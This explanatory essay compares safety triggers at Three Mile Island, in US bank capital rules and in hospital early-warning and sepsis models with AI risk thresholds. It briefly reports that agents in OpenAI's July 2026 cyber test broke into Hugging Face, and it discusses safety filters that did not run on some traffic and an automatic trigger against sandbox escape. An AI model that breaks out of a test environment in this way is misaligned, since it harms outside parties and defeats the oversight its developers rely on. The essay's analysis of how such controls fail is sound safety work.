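The misleading indicator was a light that showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The plant had installed the light because the valve had also stuck open about a year earlier. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a command to close "is not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown the staff whether it was closed.

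A record that a safeguard is switched on can mislead an AI developer in the same way. Anthropic activated its filters for biological weapons in May 2025, but for almost a year they did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. To find such a gap, a developer has to send forbidden requests through every route and check whether the filters stop them.

The backup water supply at Three Mile Island also failed. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), published eight days after the accident began, reported that closed valves had cut off both sets of backup pumps. IChemE says staff had failed to reset an isolation valve after a test a few days before the accident. The test was meant to confirm that the safeguard worked, but it had helped to disable it. OpenAI's cyber test in July 2026 also created danger when the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face.

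### Capital levels for banks

US banks are subject to a trigger rule called prompt corrective action. Congress created it in 1991 because regulators had let failing savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, which made their eventual losses larger. The rule is based on capital, which is roughly what a bank would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before its depositors, or the fund that insures them, lose money.

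The table gives two of the ratios that regulators use. The first compares a bank's capital with its assets, weighted by risk so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond. The second, the leverage ratio, compares a narrower measure of capital with all the bank's assets.

| Level | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
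| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Permission to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used; tangible equity is at or below 2% of assets | Normally a government takeover within 90 days |

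This design has advantages over most AI frameworks. The consequences become more severe in steps, and the regulator must act even if the bank objects. The 2 percent level also provides a safety margin, because a regulator that closes a bank while it still has some capital should be able to repay depositors in full.

The margin has often been too small. After the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rule in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Among banks that came under the rule because their capital had fallen, every one that later failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never come under the rule.

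GAO blamed the use of capital as the indicator. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's loans and earnings deteriorate first, and its capital falls only once the bank records the losses, when it may be too late to save the bank. GAO found that measures of loan quality and ready cash were important predictors of failure, and recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. Regulators could have acted sooner without new triggers, but GAO found that they did not do so consistently. The comparison of losses leaves out banks that raised capital in time and survived, so it may understate the rule's benefits.

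### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised under this rule shortly before it failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value these bonds at roughly what it had paid, so the losses did not reduce its capital ratios.

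A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. A bank has $100 billion of assets, including $40 billion of bonds, and $8 billion of capital, so its leverage ratio is 8 percent. If the bonds lose 15 percent of their value, or $6 billion, the ratio in the bank's accounts is still 8 percent, and the bank counts as well capitalised. At market prices it has $2 billion of capital and $94 billion of assets, a ratio of about 2.1 percent, just above the level at which the government normally takes over a bank.

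A bank that holds its bonds until they mature gets its money back, so a paper loss on them does not matter if depositors stay. But Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did not reflect how quickly its depositors might leave. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology companies in close contact with each other. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some bonds it was not holding to maturity. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to take out another $100 billion the day after.

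*Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses and did too little about the ones they identified. The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Those warnings were better evidence of danger than the capital ratio, but they did not trigger any fixed action.

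AI developers have a comparable problem with models that depend on safeguards. Alder's filtered model may be safe as long as nobody steals its weights, but its score of 27 tasks would be the same however well the weights were protected. Alder therefore needs a separate trigger for signs of theft.

### Early warning scores in hospitals

Hospital staff need to notice when a patient is getting worse, even if no single measurement is alarming. The UK's Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score in 2012 and updated it in 2017. A nurse measures the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each measurement adds 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2.

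| Score | How often staff repeat the measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse decides whether the patient needs more |
| 3 for any one measurement | At least every hour | Urgent review by the ward's doctors |
| 5 or 6 | At least every hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

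Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), has an oxygen level of 95 percent (1), an upper blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 98 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1), and is fully alert (0). The total is 6, which calls for an urgent assessment although no measurement scores more than 2. If the pulse rises to 115, it scores 2 instead of 1, and the total of 7 makes the case an emergency.

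Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to Discriminate Patients at Risk*, tested the score on 198,755 sets of measurements from one hospital. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen case with a bad outcome above one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.89 for death within 24 hours but only 0.72 for cardiac arrest. Even a well-tested score can therefore predict one danger much better than another.

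The low thresholds mostly trigger more measurements, which take little effort. A false alarm at a score of 3 takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the next measurement usually corrects it. Alder could similarly test monthly instead of quarterly once a model has passed a low threshold.

The score also has a correction for people with chronic lung disease whose oxygen levels are normally low. An oxygen level of 90 percent would add 3 points on the standard scale and make them look sicker than they are. The 2017 version has a second oxygen scale for these patients, on which 90 percent adds nothing. A threshold for AI models might need a similar correction for models with published weights.

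An accurate alarm is useless if nobody responds. *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports a trial of an older kind of trigger in 23 Australian hospitals. In about half of them, staff were supposed to call an emergency team when a patient met set criteria. They did so for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The hospitals with emergency teams did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care than the others.

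### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best if it starts early. Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although Epic had published little about how well it worked. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

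*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was only 0.63. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
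| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients it caught were already receiving treatment. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

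Staff would have to check even more alerts per case where sepsis is rarer. Suppose only 2 percent of patients in another hospital have sepsis, and the model still catches 33 percent of them and wrongly flags 17 percent of the others. Of 10,000 patients, it would flag 66 with sepsis and 1,666 without, so staff would have to examine about 26 patients for each case found. A trigger for dangerous AI models would have the same problem if very few models were dangerous.

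Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their hospital before testing it. Later studies give this explanation some support, because they found that the model's performance varied with the setting. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) tested it in nine hospitals and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. A separate study of 24 hospitals found that daily alerts rose by 43 percent in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

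The model also took account of antibiotic orders, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed this. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. When they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, the AUC fell to 0.53. The model was hardly better than chance when its warning would have been most useful.

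The model can still be useful in the right setting. In a randomised trial in one hospital's emergency department, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they didn't (Tarabichi et al., 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model to depend less on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

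This is the closest available test of moving a threshold between settings, and the result is discouraging for a common AI threshold. Hospitals treat the same disease and often record the same measurements, yet the model did much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. AI models probably differ from each other more than hospitals do, so a rival would have to check what a score of 25 means for its own models before adopting Alder's threshold of 25 tasks.

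### Whether AI lacks a stable baseline

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, doubt that AI developers can yet set limits as mature industries do. Most of those industries judge whether a system is acceptable using a stable baseline and criteria set in advance. AI developers often compare a new model with a baseline that moves, such as their own last model or a competitor's, which can hide a rise in total risk. Their test scores also depend on how the model is prompted.

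As Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge, other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. A European transport rule requires a new system to be at least as good overall as those already in use. This rule works better for railways than for AI models because existing railways have a long safety record and change slowly.

The main reply is that older industries also began with poor data. If nuclear regulators had waited for good data, reactors would have run for decades without any trip settings. According to the NRC's 2021 guide, many older plants set their permitted values without a consistent, formal analysis of how their instruments would perform. The NRC also reports that methods varied between plants, and that an industry standard begun in the mid-1970s did not appear until 1982. The standard did not require plants to cover random errors with 95 percent probability and confidence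 until its 2018 revision, about 60 years after the first US commercial reactor started up.

That is a good argument for having AI thresholds now, but it does not show that they will improve in the same way. Water at 2,391 psi puts the same stress on the same pipe every year, so what engineers learned from each incident report still applied over the next decade. But a developer that carefully calibrates a test on this year's models may find that next year's models solve every task in it.

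But banks and hospitals don't have fully stable baselines either. Rising interest rates changed what a capital ratio meant, and a pandemic did the same for sepsis scores. Their experience suggests that a rule can keep working through such changes if people notice them quickly and recalibrate. This was easier for hospitals, which found out within days which patients had sepsis, than it will be for AI developers, which may never learn how many attacks their models enabled.

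### Which AI thresholds meet the conditions

The triggers that worked best in these three systems used indicators that were closely tied to the danger and that staff measured often enough to act in time. The action was fixed in advance, and someone other than the operator could check it. When a trigger moved to a new setting, someone had to test it there before relying on it. The table applies the first four of these conditions to the main AI triggers.

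| Trigger | Tied to the danger | Known in time | Action fixed in advance | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes | Yes, but mostly duties to report and test | Possible from chip records |
| Perplexity | Loosely | Yes, daily during pretraining | No | Not yet |
| Help with biological weapons | Closely in wording, loosely in most tests | Not reliably | Yes | Some, but much evidence is private |
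| Ability to carry out cyber attacks | Closely | Often late | Yes | Some, by AISI and companies |
| Pace of AI research | Fairly closely | Late, unless the developer forecasts it | Partly | Only of a judgement about causes |
| Internet connection during OpenAI's training | Closely, for escape from a sandbox | Usually, if monitoring works | Yes, work stops automatically | Only with access to the company |

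The internet trigger is most like a reactor trip, because a machine can detect a forbidden connection and stop the work without waiting for people to decide. But it only protects against one kind of danger, and a model with no internet connection could still be very dangerous after its release.

The cyber attack threshold comes closest of the capability thresholds to meeting the conditions. Evaluators can test the ability directly, and the main weakness is timing, as OpenAI found with Astra. Biological thresholds depend on indirect evidence, like the indicator light at Three Mile Island. The pace of AI research, like bank capital, may show a change only months after it began. Anthropic's decision to count a doubling it expects is a sensible way to reduce this delay.

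Outside checks are weak for all of these triggers. Ziosi and colleagues describe earlier research on AI audits in which the developer often chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The difference from reactors is greatest after something goes wrong. A reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit cannot restart until the NRC agrees, whereas OpenAI needed nobody's permission to resume its cyber tests in July 2026, two days after it found a serious break-in by its agents.
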